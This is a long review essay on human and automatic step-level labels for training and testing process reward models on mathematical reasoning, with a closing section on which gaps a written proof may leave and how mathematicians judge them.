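The reward model trained on step labels beat a simple vote by almost nine points, while the one trained on final answers beat it by less than three. On 234 questions from recent school science and mathematics exams, the step-label method solved 72.9%, the final-answer method 63.8% and the vote 61.3%. The final-answer model did worse than the step-label model even though its training set was about ten times as large.

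The smaller experiment explains part of the gap. A program that checks only final answers rewards solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When the researchers instead trained an outcome model on whole-solution verdicts from their large reward model, it improved noticeably, but the model trained on individual steps was still better. Lightman and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to step labels showing where the mistake is. This is plausible, because a reward model trained only on whether a long solution is wrong has to infer which step is wrong.

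An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that step labels gave almost no advantage in final answers. Reward models chose among 96 solutions to each grade-school word problem. The chosen answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with a reward model trained on final answers and 14.1% with one trained on step labels. Among solutions with right answers, 4.4% and 3.5% respectively had faulty reasoning, but the uncertainty in both figures is far larger than the difference between them. The study found a larger gap in reasoning errors between models trained without a reward model.

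The two studies are compatible, and I would not read the first as evidence that step labels don't help.

Uesato and colleagues had only 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, about one-eightieth of what PRM800K provides. With so few, they made the step-based reward model by slightly adjusting the one already trained on final answers, instead of training it from scratch, so the two models were unlikely to differ much. In Lightman and colleagues' experiments, a small amount of step supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and step supervision did better as the amount of data grew.

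MATH was a hard test for the models of 2023, but by 2025 GPT-5 Pro was scoring above 96.5% on the 2024 AIME, a harder American high-school contest, according to Pandit and colleagues. The 78.2% therefore doesn't measure what current models can do, but the experiments are still useful for comparing the two kinds of feedback.

### More judges and more help

Later projects collected far fewer labels and spent more effort on each. They were mostly building tests, where a wrong label can penalize a model for a correct answer.

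*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions, each labeled with the position of its first error or as having no errors. A team at Alibaba recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise and required them to complete a tutorial and pass an exam. The annotators still told the team that they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, which made them slower and less accurate. The team then gave them reference solutions as well as answers, but told them to keep checking the model's work step by step. Lightman and colleagues had decided the opposite. A reference solution makes a difficult problem much easier to judge, but it can also make a valid but unusual approach look suspicious.

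Three experts labeled each solution. If they didn't all agree, the team added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three had given the same label. The team discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed. It also discarded the under 1% of solutions in which the annotators found no error although the final answer was wrong. In total, it discarded about 30% of the solutions.

The agreement figures show how hard the task was. Among the solutions that survived, the first three experts agreed on about 66%, averaged over the four problem sets. Counting the discarded solutions as well, they agreed on a little under half. Agreement was lower on harder problems and on solutions with errors:

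| Problem set and verdict | First three experts agreed | Three of five agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems, no error | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| Grade-school problems, error | 66.7% | 12.1% |
| Hardest olympiad-level set, no error | 80.1% | 6.2% |
| Hardest olympiad-level set, error | 47.8% | 26.6% |

In the last row, two of the five experts disagreed with the published label in more than a quarter of the solutions. Discarding the worst disagreements makes the remaining labels more reliable but also removes many cases that people find difficult. Models therefore probably score higher on *ProcessBench* than they would on an unfiltered sample, where some solutions would have no agreed label.

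Labeling steps does not always require expertise. BIG-Bench Mistake covers five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them and multistep arithmetic. In one example, a model sorts four words and leaves out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step, which any careful reader can see. Tyen and colleagues hired annotators without special knowledge and gave them written guidelines. At least three annotators labeled each solution up to its first error, and the majority decided. Agreement was almost perfect, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.979 and 0.998. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and works with any number of judges. For the fifth kind of puzzle, matching brackets, the team mostly used a program instead of people because the solutions hardly varied.

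Tyen and colleagues chose these puzzles partly because mistakes in them are unambiguous, so the agreement shows that ordinary people can label such tasks well, but not that they could label an olympiad proof. The doctoral-level experts on *ProcessBench* agreed much less often because their task was harder.

Pandit and colleagues hired 52 annotators for *Hard2Verify* through a company called Turing, and 35 of them had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The researchers first labeled three solutions themselves and revised the instructions after going through examples with the annotators. One annotator then labeled every step of a solution, and the labels went through three rounds of review. On average, the first pass took 90 minutes per solution and the review took 63 minutes. For 200 solutions this comes to 510 hours, which matches the reported total of more than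 500. That is about 16 minutes for each of the 1,860 steps, while the labeler of the 20! solution spent about 40 seconds per rating.

The annotators had the official solution and could use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models as aids. Allowing language models is understandable when a single solution can take four hours, but if an annotator uses a model similar to the one under test, both may miss the same error, and the model under test will get credit for missing it. Repeated review also differs from separate votes, because a reviewer sees the existing label and needs a reason to change it, while a second annotator has to reach a label independently. Review is better for catching slips but worse for measuring how uncertain a label is.

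For *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 graduate students in science and engineering and 10 reviewers, screening candidates on English reading, university entrance mathematics scores and undergraduate courses. Annotators had to solve each problem themselves before judging it. Two people labeled each item independently, and experts settled the disagreements. The team excluded all labels from any annotator whose accuracy against the settled labels fell below 90%.

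This cut-off isn't necessarily stricter than PRM800K's 75%, because the two measure different things. MathDebugger's annotators judged whether a whole question or answer was correct and, if it wasn't, what type of error came first. Guessing would get the correctness judgment right half the time, but it would rarely work for PRM800K's labelers, who had to pick out an acceptable step from a solution that might have ten or more steps. Agreement on MathDebugger fell as the problems got harder. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several judges, was 0.87 for the correctness of answers to grade-school problems and 0.76 for competition-style ones.

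| Project | Who labeled | What they could consult | How a label became final |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K (Lightman and colleagues) | Labelers including doctoral students, after a 30-question test | True final answer | One labeler's rating |
| *ProcessBench* | Doctoral-level experts, after an exam | Reference solution and answer | Three matching labels from at most five experts |
| BIG-Bench Mistake (Tyen and colleagues) | People without special expertise | Written guidelines | Majority of at least three |
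| Hard2Verify (Pandit and colleagues) | 52 annotators, 35 with graduate degrees | Official solution, internet, software, language models | One label and three rounds of review |
| MathDebugger (Liang and colleagues) | 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers | Calculators and reference materials | Two independent labels, then expert review |

### What step labels are used for now

In 2023, human step labels were used mainly to train reward models, and some teams still use them that way. *ProcessBench* trained a small process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K and compared it with five published models trained largely on automatically produced labels. On a score that averages accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, the model trained on PRM800K got 56.5, and the others got between 26.6 and 42.1. The human labels produced the better model even though they were two years old and covered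 easier problems than the newer automatic ones.

Step labels have become less central to training language models themselves, at least in public research. Pandit and colleagues credit most open progress in mathematical reasoning to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which needs no step labels. They also report that rewarding individual steps had brought only limited gains over rewarding final answers. Process reward models still help choose among candidate solutions, though researchers increasingly ask a general language model to write a critique of each step instead. The leading companies don't publish their training methods, so they may use human step labels more than the public record suggests.

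By 2025, these projects used most of their new human labels to test such automatic judges. Old tests had become too easy to be informative. One process reward model scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*, where stronger models had written the solutions and most problems asked for a proof. Liang and colleagues want to use their labels to test models that clean up synthetic training data. They also found that a model was slightly better at fixing a problem when told what type of error the problem contained.

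In 2026, researchers also used human labels to study the models that write the solutions, as Yeadon and colleagues did in physics. Others were still trying to remove noise from automatic labels for training. People now label fewer steps than they did for PRM800K, but each label can affect the reported score of every model tested.

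## Wrong labels in public step-level datasets

No published audit seems to give an error rate for the labels in PRM800K, ProcessBench or Math-Shepherd. The 75% threshold for PRM800K's labelers was only an entry requirement, not a measure of how accurate their labels were. However, people have rechecked part of one benchmark, and repeated comparisons with human labels show how unreliable automatic labels can be.

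### What rechecking has found

Users of PRM800K have questioned its labels on GitHub. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/prm800k issues and pull requests* lists one discussion titled "Incorrect trainning data?" and another titled "Question about the correctness of step-level rating". Both drew three comments and are now closed. None of the 19 titles on the list mentions a corrected release.

To build a training set, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, used a 32-billion-parameter language model to recheck the PRM800K steps that people had marked −1. The model looked for mathematical errors and for conflicts with the problem or earlier steps, and the researchers dropped the sample if it found none. About 345,000 samples from PRM800K remained. Nobody determined who was right when the model and the labeler disagreed. Some of the dropped labels were probably false alarms,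 but others may have marked real errors that the model missed, or true steps that the labeler rejected because checking them took pencil and paper. The researchers accepted every positive and neutral label, so the filter couldn't find errors that labelers had overlooked.

Song and colleagues had five volunteers check 10% of PRMBench's 6,216 items. Most items are solutions labeled correct into which GPT-4o inserted an error. The volunteers judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, and more than 98% different from the original. Up to 8% of the items, or about 500, may therefore be faulty. The volunteers were judging the changes, so they had little reason to look for mistakes already in the original solutions. Those solutions came from PRM800K, where labelers had marked every step correct. If a labeler missed an error, a model that flags it may lose points on PRMBench.

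The only evidence about wrong labels in ProcessBench comes from its original annotation. The annotators found no mistake in a few solutions (under 1%) whose final answers had been marked wrong. In each case, they had overlooked a mistake, the reference answer was wrong or the automatic comparison of answers had failed. The low rate is reassuring, but the annotators could see the reference answer, so they knew when to keep looking. This check also can't detect mistakes they overlooked in solutions with the right final answer.

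Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, rechecked some of the human scores for whole proofs in IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad-level solutions. They had language models read each proof several times, first whole and then in smaller and smaller parts, and reject it as soon as any reading found an error. Then they manually reviewed a sample of the rejected proofs that human graders had given full marks. Of 50 such rejections by three strong models, 27 were for a critical error that the graders had missed, 15 were for a minor flaw and 8 were unfounded. For a smaller model, 18 of 20 rejections were unfounded.

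Those counts don't directly give the share of bad labels, because the reviewers looked only at proofs that a model had rejected. GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of the full-mark proofs, and 10 of the 20 rejections in its sample were for critical errors, which suggests that roughly 7% or 8% of the full-mark proofs are seriously flawed. With a sample of 20, anything from about 4% to 11% is plausible. The estimate leaves out errors that both the graders and GPT-5-mini missed, and the reviewers had an interest in their method being right. Even so, this is a high error rate for expert graders, and step labels on similar problems could easily have the same weakness.

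### How a step label goes wrong

One ProcessBench problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two sides have opposite signs, and gets 28 instead of 152. The published label is 2. ProcessBench numbers steps from 0, so the label refers to the third step, which contains the false rule.

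A tired labeler might accept the false rule because it looks like a true one for sines. A labeler who works backward from the answer might blame the last step, where 28 appears. Anyone who loads the data and counts steps from 1 will blame the second step, which has no error.

Annotators can easily mark an error too late, because the step that most visibly leads to the wrong answer often comes after the first false one. For their physics labels, Yeadon and colleagues told annotators to record the first false step, even if a later one was more responsible for the wrong answer. They also decided not to count a plausible but unsupported claim as false merely because its justification was incomplete. Even with these rules, Yeadon and colleagues had to settle the label themselves for 42 of the 237 solutions.

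The answer key can also be wrong. In his talk on process supervision, Lightman estimated offhand that about 6% of the questions in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems, have wrong answers. A careful human labeler can disagree with a wrong key, but Monte Carlo labeling counts every continuation that reaches the true answer as a failure, so a flawless solution can get a 0 on every step.

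A program can also reject a right answer when the key is correct. *TinyV* (2025) examines this problem using four model-written responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. Rule-based checkers often rejected correct answers because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Two language models used as verifiers also found three questions with wrong reference answers. A checker's mistakes affect any Monte Carlo label that relies on it.

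### How small error rates add up

Even if only 2% of step labels are wrong, about 28% of 16-step solutions (1 − 0.98¹⁶) would contain at least one wrong label, assuming the errors are independent. That share would be about 15% with an error rate of 1%, and 56% with an error rate of 5%.

One mistake can also spread to other labels. Suppose a labeler wrongly rejects step 3 of a flawless 16-step solution. If the project judges each step separately, one label is wrong. Under the rule that Uesato and colleagues used, which rejects every step from the first error on, 14 labels are wrong. If labeling stops at the first error, one label is wrong and the 13 later steps get no label.

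Real labeling errors aren't independent. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a human label as an imperfect measurement and attributes its noise to the item, the annotator and the circumstances. Every labeler is more likely to make mistakes on a hard problem, and knowing that the solution's final answer is wrong might have the same effect. Suppose 100 solutions of 16 steps contain 32 wrong labels, which is again 2%. Then 68 solutions are clean if each wrong label is in a different solution, and 92 are clean if the wrong labels come four to a solution. Clustering leaves fewer solutions with errors than independence would, but those solutions are likely to be on hard problems, where good labels are most useful.

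When most steps are correct, "wrong" labels are less trustworthy than the overall error rate suggests. Take 1,000 steps, of which 950 are correct and 50 are wrong, and a labeler who misjudges 2% of each kind. The labeler rejects 49 of the wrong steps and 19 of the correct ones. Only 20 of the 1,000 labels are mistaken, but 19 of the 68 "wrong" labels, or 28%, are false alarms. In general, if w is the share of steps that are really wrong and e is the labeler's error rate on both kinds of step:

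false-alarm share = e(1 − w) / (e(1 − w) + (1 − e)w)

With e fixed at 2%, the result depends heavily on w:

| Steps that are really wrong | "Wrong" labels that are false alarms |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 26% | 5% |
| 42% | 3% |

The third row is close to the second phase of PRM800K, in which about 74% of labeled steps were correct, and the fourth matches the share of steps that annotators rejected in Hard2Verify. This supports showing labelers mostly flawed solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did, although the advantage shrinks if labelers who expect errors reject more good steps. As models improve and wrong steps become rarer, labelers will have to be more accurate to keep the share of false alarms from rising.

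### How noisy automatic labels are

Nobody seems to have audited Math-Shepherd's released labels, but Xie and colleagues tested the Monte Carlo method behind them by comparing labels it produced with the human labels in PRM800K's test data. Hard labels, which count a step as correct if at least one continuation from it succeeds, matched the human labels on 61% to 67% of steps across seven models. Larger models did no better. For example, one with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while one with 1.5 billion reached 67%.

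That's poor agreement, since a program that marked every step correct would match people about 74% of the time on data with the same mix as the second phase of PRM800K. Some of the disagreements may be mistakes by PRM800K's labelers, or true steps that they rejected because they were hard to verify, but these are unlikely to account for a third of the labels. Xie and colleagues' filter for continuations that succeed by correcting the step raised agreement to 71% at best.

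*SCAN* compares the first error found by Monte Carlo labeling with the human label on ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions. When the model that writes the continuations rarely solves a problem, the automatic label tends to come too early, because the model fails even from a correct step. A stronger model often places the error too late, because it corrects the mistake and its continuations keep succeeding until more errors accumulate. When the model usually solves the problem, the automatic label tends to be close to the right step but often misses it.

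The number of successful continuations gives some idea of which labels to distrust. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which concerns problems with images as well as text, models each step as having an unknown chance of leading to the right answer. A step with one successful continuation out of eight gets the same hard label as a step with six. But if every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely before sampling, the probability that the true chance is below a quarter is 70% for the first step and about 0.1% for the second.

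A stricter rule for labeling steps correct doesn't solve this. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried requiring more successes out of eight before counting a step as correct. Their reward models' ProcessBench score fell from 40.2 with the loosest rule to 29.5 with the strictest, probably because the strict rule labels difficult but correct steps as wrong. Dropping doubtful steps, or giving them less weight in training, seems safer than reversing their labels.

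Asking a language model to judge each step directly gives a second set of automatic labels. Zhang and colleagues did this for 860,000 solutions and kept only the 40% or so on which the model and the Monte Carlo labels agreed about where the error was. On the rest, at least one of the two methods must be wrong about where the error is. Both methods can also make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't guarantee that the remaining labels are right.

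### What noisy labels do to a reward model

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on labels from different sources and tested them with best-of-8 selection and on ProcessBench. The last column of the table shows their accuracy on ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step.

| Source of labels | Examples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench | Right answer, faulty step |
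|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 3.8 |
| Monte Carlo (Zhang and colleagues) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 22.2 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 26.2 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 38.2 |

The model trained on human labels was again the best at finding errors, although it had the fewest examples. But all four reward models were worse at choosing answers than a simple vote among the eight solutions, which got 66.2%.

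Training on 3 million Monte Carlo examples instead of 860,000 didn't close the gap, and the ProcessBench score was essentially unchanged at 40.2. If the errors were random, the larger dataset should have helped, since a model can average out random mistakes. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) explains why averaging can fail for human labels on short texts such as tweets. People's mistakes depend on the text, so they follow patterns a model can learn, and robustness to random errors doesn't carry over. Monte Carlo mistakes also have regular causes, and a reward model can learn from them that recoverable errors are fine.

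Xie and colleagues compared a reward model trained on raw Monte Carlo labels with one trained on cleaned labels. The raw-label model gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step in one solution that treats 481 as prime, although 481 equals 13 × 37, and the cleaned-label model gave it 35.8. In another solution, a step correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23. The raw-label model gave that step 40.3, and the cleaned-label model gave it 89.1.

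The case for accepting noisy labels is that cleaning them costs much less than hiring people. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the 1.5 million of their 3 million examples to which both automatic methods gave the same label, the ProcessBench score of the model trained on hard labels rose from 40.2 to 66.5, ten points above the model trained on PRM800K. Xie and colleagues raised their score from 30.4 to 57.4 by removing false credit and then using the reward model to revise labels that differed strongly from its predictions. Pala and colleagues raised theirs from 65.2 to 69.5 by adding 55,000 filtered, automatically labeled examples to their PRM800K data.

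*SCAN* reduces the effect of a model's own weakness on step labels without using an outside judge. It divides the model's success rate from a step by its success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. If a model solves a problem half the time and succeeds from a certain step in three of eight attempts, the step's score rises from 0.375 to 0.75. Near the apparent first error, where the exact position is least certain, *SCAN* uses these scores instead of hard labels. Labeling 197,000 examples this way took about 375 GPU hours, and a reward model trained on them scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K.

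That advantage comes from the easier problem sets. On OlympiadBench, one of ProcessBench's two hardest problem sets, the *SCAN* model found the first error in 44% of flawed solutions, compared with 36% for the PRM800K model. But it accepted only 48% of the flawless solutions, compared with 87% for the PRM800K model. For a user whose solutions are mostly correct, the PRM800K model would be the better choice on hard problems, because the *SCAN* model would reject about half of the correct solutions.

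Noise in the human labels presumably matters too, but its effect is harder to isolate. Pala and colleagues' model trained only on their filtered PRM800K data scored 65.2, compared with the 58.5 they list for an earlier model trained on PRM800K. But they had also changed the training method to make their model predict the type of error before scoring the step, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the filter.

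I think noisy labels are reasonable for training if someone filters them first, but they are a poor choice for testing. Researchers discovered the weaknesses of Monte Carlo labels only because they had human labels to compare them with.

### What noisy labels do to a ranking

Errors in test data are an old problem in machine learning. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* documents them in ten datasets, including ones for image and text classification. Errors that affect all models equally lower every score without changing the ranking, but the ranking can change if some models are more likely than others to agree with the wrong labels.

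On PRMBench, the best model that Song and colleagues tested scored 68.8 and another scored 68.2. Up to 8% of the items are faulty, so that gap is too small to show reliably which model is better. The 20-point gap between the top score and that of the reward model trained with *Math-Shepherd*'s method is much too large for faulty items to explain.

Final answers can also be noisy labels when they stand in for a judgment of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with correct final answers and found faulty steps in 5.1% of those to grade-school problems and 43.4% of those to the hardest set. Best-of-8 selection counts all of these solutions as correct, so a reward model loses a point when it correctly rejects one in favor of a solution with a wrong answer. This helps explain why, in the table above, the model trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo examples came first in best-of-8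 selection, while the model trained on human labels came first at finding errors.

Label errors lower the scores of strong judges most. GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the full-mark proofs in IMO-GradingBench when it read each proof once, and 85.0% when it used Huang and colleagues' repeated readings. By the official labels, the more careful method was worse at recognizing good proofs. But if half of the proofs it rejected are flawed, as the manual review suggests, it accepted about 92% of the sound proofs, and most or all of the apparent loss disappears.

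Huang and colleagues concluded that such benchmarks no longer reliably measure the strongest models, and used GPT-5 to label a new set of university-level problems for testing weaker models. GPT-5's labels avoid the human graders' oversights, but a weaker model that catches an error GPT-5 missed will be marked wrong.

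## How much a written proof may leave out

Judges sometimes disagree about whether a proof may leave out the justification for a step. A false line is an error in any proof, but nearly every published proof has gaps, most of them deliberate. A person who grades a model's proof therefore needs some idea of which gaps are acceptable.

### Why proofs have gaps

The classical proof that √2 is irrational supposes that a² = 2b² for whole numbers a and b with no common factor. Then a² is even, and "therefore a is even". Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, uses this "therefore" as an example of a gap. Most mathematicians won't notice the gap, but a beginning student may have to work out that an odd number 2k + 1 has the square 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd, so a must be even if a² is.

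Writing out every step of a proof is impractical. Nicolas Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians who published under that name, thought that even the smallest proof at the start of their book on set theory would take several hundred signs in a fully formal language. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in 2003 that people publish proofs to communicate, and that the efficient way to do this is to give an informed reader enough to reconstruct the rest. He called a step that the writer has in mind but leaves out an enthymematic gap. A gap is more worrying if the writer never worked through the step, which Fallis called an untraversed gap, or if nobody in the field has, which he called a universally untraversed gap.

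Different kinds of gap look alike on the page, and referees have to find out which kind they are dealing with. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people about refereeing, 87 of them journal editors. According to these interviews, referees seldom find a plain mistake. More often they get stuck at a step they can't follow, and the author tries to fill the gap. Authors often succeed, but occasionally one withdraws the paper. Two referees spent a whole summer on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, emailing him questions every day.

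### Proofs as pointers to formal derivations

One long-standing view is that a proof may leave out steps if it could still be turned into a formal proof. The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane described an ordinary proof as a sketch with enough detail for a "routine translation" into a formal one. Since 2004, the philosopher Jody Azzouni has defended a looser version, in which an informal proof indicates a machine-checkable derivation without being an abbreviation of it. Azzouni uses this to explain why mathematicians agree so readily about which proofs are good.

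Hamami worked out Mac Lane's view in detail. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a proof is rigorous by the standards of working mathematicians, a typical trained reader can break each of its inferences into smaller ones that are immediately clear.
2. Each immediately clear inference is an instance of a rule that the reader acquired in training, such as "if X² is even, X is even".
3. The reader acquired each such rule by deriving it from simpler rules and known results, which came from still simpler ones, back to elementary logic and a few axioms.
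4. Elementary logic and those axioms can be expressed in a formal system.
5. Replacing every rule by its derivation therefore turns the original proof into a formal proof.

The logician John Alan Robinson objected that formalizing a proof is often surprisingly hard and can feel like a new mathematical problem. Hamami replies that a "routine" procedure is mechanical but not necessarily easy, since it can be long and tedious. This is a good answer for the last three parts of the argument, where the work is substitution. It is weaker for the first part, because breaking up an inference means searching for a proof of it, and Robinson's complaint was that the search takes ingenuity.

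Larvor (2016), in *Why the naïve Derivation Recipe model cannot explain how mathematicians' proofs secure mathematical knowledge*, raises a different problem. If an informal proof works by showing that a formal derivation exists, then the existence of that derivation is itself a mathematical claim that the informal proof has to support. Explaining that support by pointing to another derivation would start a regress. In Hamami's version, readers judge the informal proof by the rules they know, and can conclude afterward that a formal version exists. That avoids the regress, but the formal derivation then plays no part in the reader's decision, and it can't help a grader who is unsure about a gap until someone writes the derivation out.

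A third objection, from the philosopher Fenner Tanswell, is that one informal proof can correspond to several different formal ones, so something must ensure that only correct ones count. Hamami answers that the relevant formal proofs are those the translation produces, and that these are correct whenever the reader judged the original correctly, so this answer again depends mostly on the reader's judgment.

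Some philosophers doubt that formalizability is the right standard for proofs. According to *Epistemic Value of Proof*, it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value, meaning value as a source of knowledge. The length of formal derivations is another difficulty. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad defends the standard against this difficulty by describing strategies that let mathematicians write rigorous informal proofs anyway. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* responds to his defense.

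Hamami's account also depends on an empirical claim about how mathematicians actually judge proofs, which Hamami acknowledges that observation could contradict.

### Gaps that a competent reader could fill

Fallis's remarks about communication suggest a more direct test that needs no formal proof. A gap is acceptable if readers could fill it from the background knowledge they share with the writer, because the omission then saves them time and they lose nothing by it. Hamami similarly requires that the method for filling the gap be common knowledge in the field and that it work in a reasonable amount of time. A lemma that would take a typical mathematician several days to prove fails the second condition, even if everyone would eventually prove it.

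Both conditions depend on who is reading. Greiffenhagen quotes the mathematician Ralph Boas as saying that if Bochner called something obvious, one could work it out in half an hour, but if von Neumann did, a genius could prove it in three months. A standard that refers to a typical reader partly guards against omissions as large as von Neumann's, but people reading the same proof may still have different typical readers in mind.

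Even if readers could fill a gap, it's possible that nobody has. The philosopher Line Edslev Andersen interviewed mathematicians about this and concluded that refereeing limits some kinds of intentional gap in published proofs. But according to Greiffenhagen's summary of the interviews, referees typically don't check every detail. They compare results with what they already know, and look closely at those that seem surprising or suspicious. A false step that looks ordinary is therefore most likely to get through, and a writer who believes it will see no reason to explain it.

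### Rigor as the standard of a community

*How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) quotes the mathematician William Thurston on how he learned in graduate school what counts as a proof. Each field had theorems and techniques that people used without proof, and some had no known written source. Thurston was suspicious at first, but found that people in the field could explain them when asked, or name someone who could.

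What a proof may assume depends on what its readers already accept as established, only some of which is in print. This is the starting point of the argument that a community sets its own standard of rigor. An omission that is acceptable in a research seminar can therefore be unacceptable in a first course on proofs. The proof's purpose also matters. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found that mathematicians were less tolerant of a gap in a proof meant to establish a new result than in one written for recreation in an expository journal.

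Taken literally, this account would make anything a proof once enough people accepted it. Alfred Kempe published a supposed proof of the four-color theorem in 1879, and it was accepted until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. Most mathematicians would say that Kempe never had a proof, even while his argument was accepted. The philosopher Silvia De Toffoli has a more careful version, which uses the term "simil-proof" for an argument that people can share and check and that meets the community's standards. Mathematicians can be justified in accepting a simil-proof even though it might contain an error that nobody has found. This distinction is useful for grading, because a grader can be justified in accepting an argument that turns out to be wrong.

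### Four hard cases

A computation left to the reader is the easiest kind of gap to defend. One argument in Weber's study uses the fact that the sixth power of 3 + √−3 is −1728. If a proof stated this "by direct computation", a reader could check it by cubing the number to get 24√−3 and squaring that to get −1728. The gap is acceptable under all three accounts, since the formal version is mechanical, any competent reader could do the work, and no community would object. The stated value could still be wrong, and a reader who thinks the computation is beneath them won't notice a wrong sign. PRM800K's instructions were stricter than all three accounts and had labelers reject lines that took this much checking.

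Cases dismissed as similar are more dangerous. Take the invented problem about n² − 1, and suppose a model tries to prove the false claim that n² − 1 is a multiple of 3 for every n above 2:

> If n = 3k + 1, then n² − 1 = 9k² + 6k, which is a multiple of 3. The other cases are similar.

For n = 3k + 2, the same calculation gives n² − 1 = 9k² + 12k + 3, also a multiple of 3. For n = 3k it gives 9k² − 1, which is not. The sentence "the other cases are similar" is therefore true of one case and false of the other, and a reader who checked only n = 3k + 2 would be wrongly reassured. The gap is unacceptable under each account, but a reader discovers this only by trying to fill it. The best protection is to rewrite the given argument for each omitted case and check that every line is still true. In a proof that none of the numbers from 101! + 2 to 101! + 101 is prime, a writer can treat the first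 two and say "similarly" for the rest, because every j from 2 to 101 divides 101! and therefore divides 101! + j.

The accounts also differ on the phrase "by a standard argument." Suppose a proof uses it to justify the claim that a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 is not a perfect square. A number theorist knows the argument, which is that even squares leave remainder 0 and odd squares leave remainder 1. An engineer grading the same proof might never have seen it. On the reader account, the gap is acceptable for the number theorist but not for the engineer, unless the grader judges on behalf of a typical reader in the field. On Thurston's version, a grader can check the gap by asking someone in the field to produce the argument. On the derivation account, the gap is acceptable because the claim is true and provable, but a grader who already knew that wouldn't need the account.

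The idea that readers can fill the gaps in a proof is hardest to defend when the proof cites a theorem that nobody rechecks. Most readers of a long research paper couldn't prove the results it cites in any reasonable amount of time, so they rely on other people's word. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, discuss this kind of trust, in which mathematicians refer to a result without checking the details of its proof. Only about half of the 13 editors they surveyed expected referees to check every detail even of the paper under review, Greiffenhagen reports.

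The community account handles citations most naturally, since a theorem that a field has used for years without trouble has some claim to acceptance. On the derivation account, one false theorem invalidates every proof that depends on it, however carefully people read the rest. This is logically correct, and it is a good reason to separate the question of whether a cited theorem is true, which the grader may be unable to settle, from the question of whether it applies, which the grader usually can. For example, if a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. This fails for 4, which divides 2 × 2 but not 2. A proof that cited the theorem for 4 would look as well supported as one that cited it for 3.

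### How mathematicians check each other's steps

Weber observed eight research-active mathematicians at a regional American university as they read arguments in number theory and thought aloud. The first four arguments, supposedly by students in a first course on proofs, were attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, so is n. The other four were harder, and Weber described them as the sort a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. Most participants ran out of time before reaching the last two.

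| Argument | Valid | Invalid | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| a. Student: faulty algebra | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| b. Student: proof by contradiction | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| c. Student: key theorem not stated | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| d. Student: assumes the conclusion | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| e. Journal: odd perfect numbers | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| f. Journal: deliberately flawed | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| g. Journal: powers of 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| h. Journal: squares modulo a prime | 2 | 0 | 0 |

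On most arguments, all the mathematicians who reached a verdict agreed. But even the arguments they accepted had gaps. Argument b takes 3k to be positive and then writes n as 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. Read literally, this skips n = 1 and n = 2. Seven of the eight mathematicians accepted the argument, and the eighth objected to the awkward presentation of its first three lines.

Only argument c really divided the eight mathematicians. It goes from n · n = 3x directly to "thus, 3 divides n". All eight saw that the missing fact was the theorem that a prime dividing a product must divide one of its factors, but they disagreed about whether a student could use it without saying so. One reasoned that nobody would set this exercise for a class that already had the theorem, so the student must have skipped the point of the exercise. Another thought the argument was fine in general but couldn't judge it without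 knowing what the class had covered.

This is good evidence for the community account and a problem for the simplest version of the reader account. Every reader could fill the gap in seconds, yet five rejected the proof. They were grading an exercise, which is meant to show what its author can do. Any project that asks people to grade a model's proofs has to decide whether the graders should read the proofs as exercises or as mathematics. *QEDBench* (2026), a test of model graders on university-level proofs, uses two standards for this kind of judgment.

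Weber also counted 225 occasions on which a mathematician read an assertion that could be judged. They accepted 122 without comment, rejected 20 and couldn't decide about 6. They accepted the other 77 after some thought, and Weber classified their reasons. In 15 cases the mathematician constructed what amounted to a proof of the missing step, and in 33 they gave an informal argument based on the properties of the numbers involved. In 19 cases they relied on examples, and the other 10 fitted no category.

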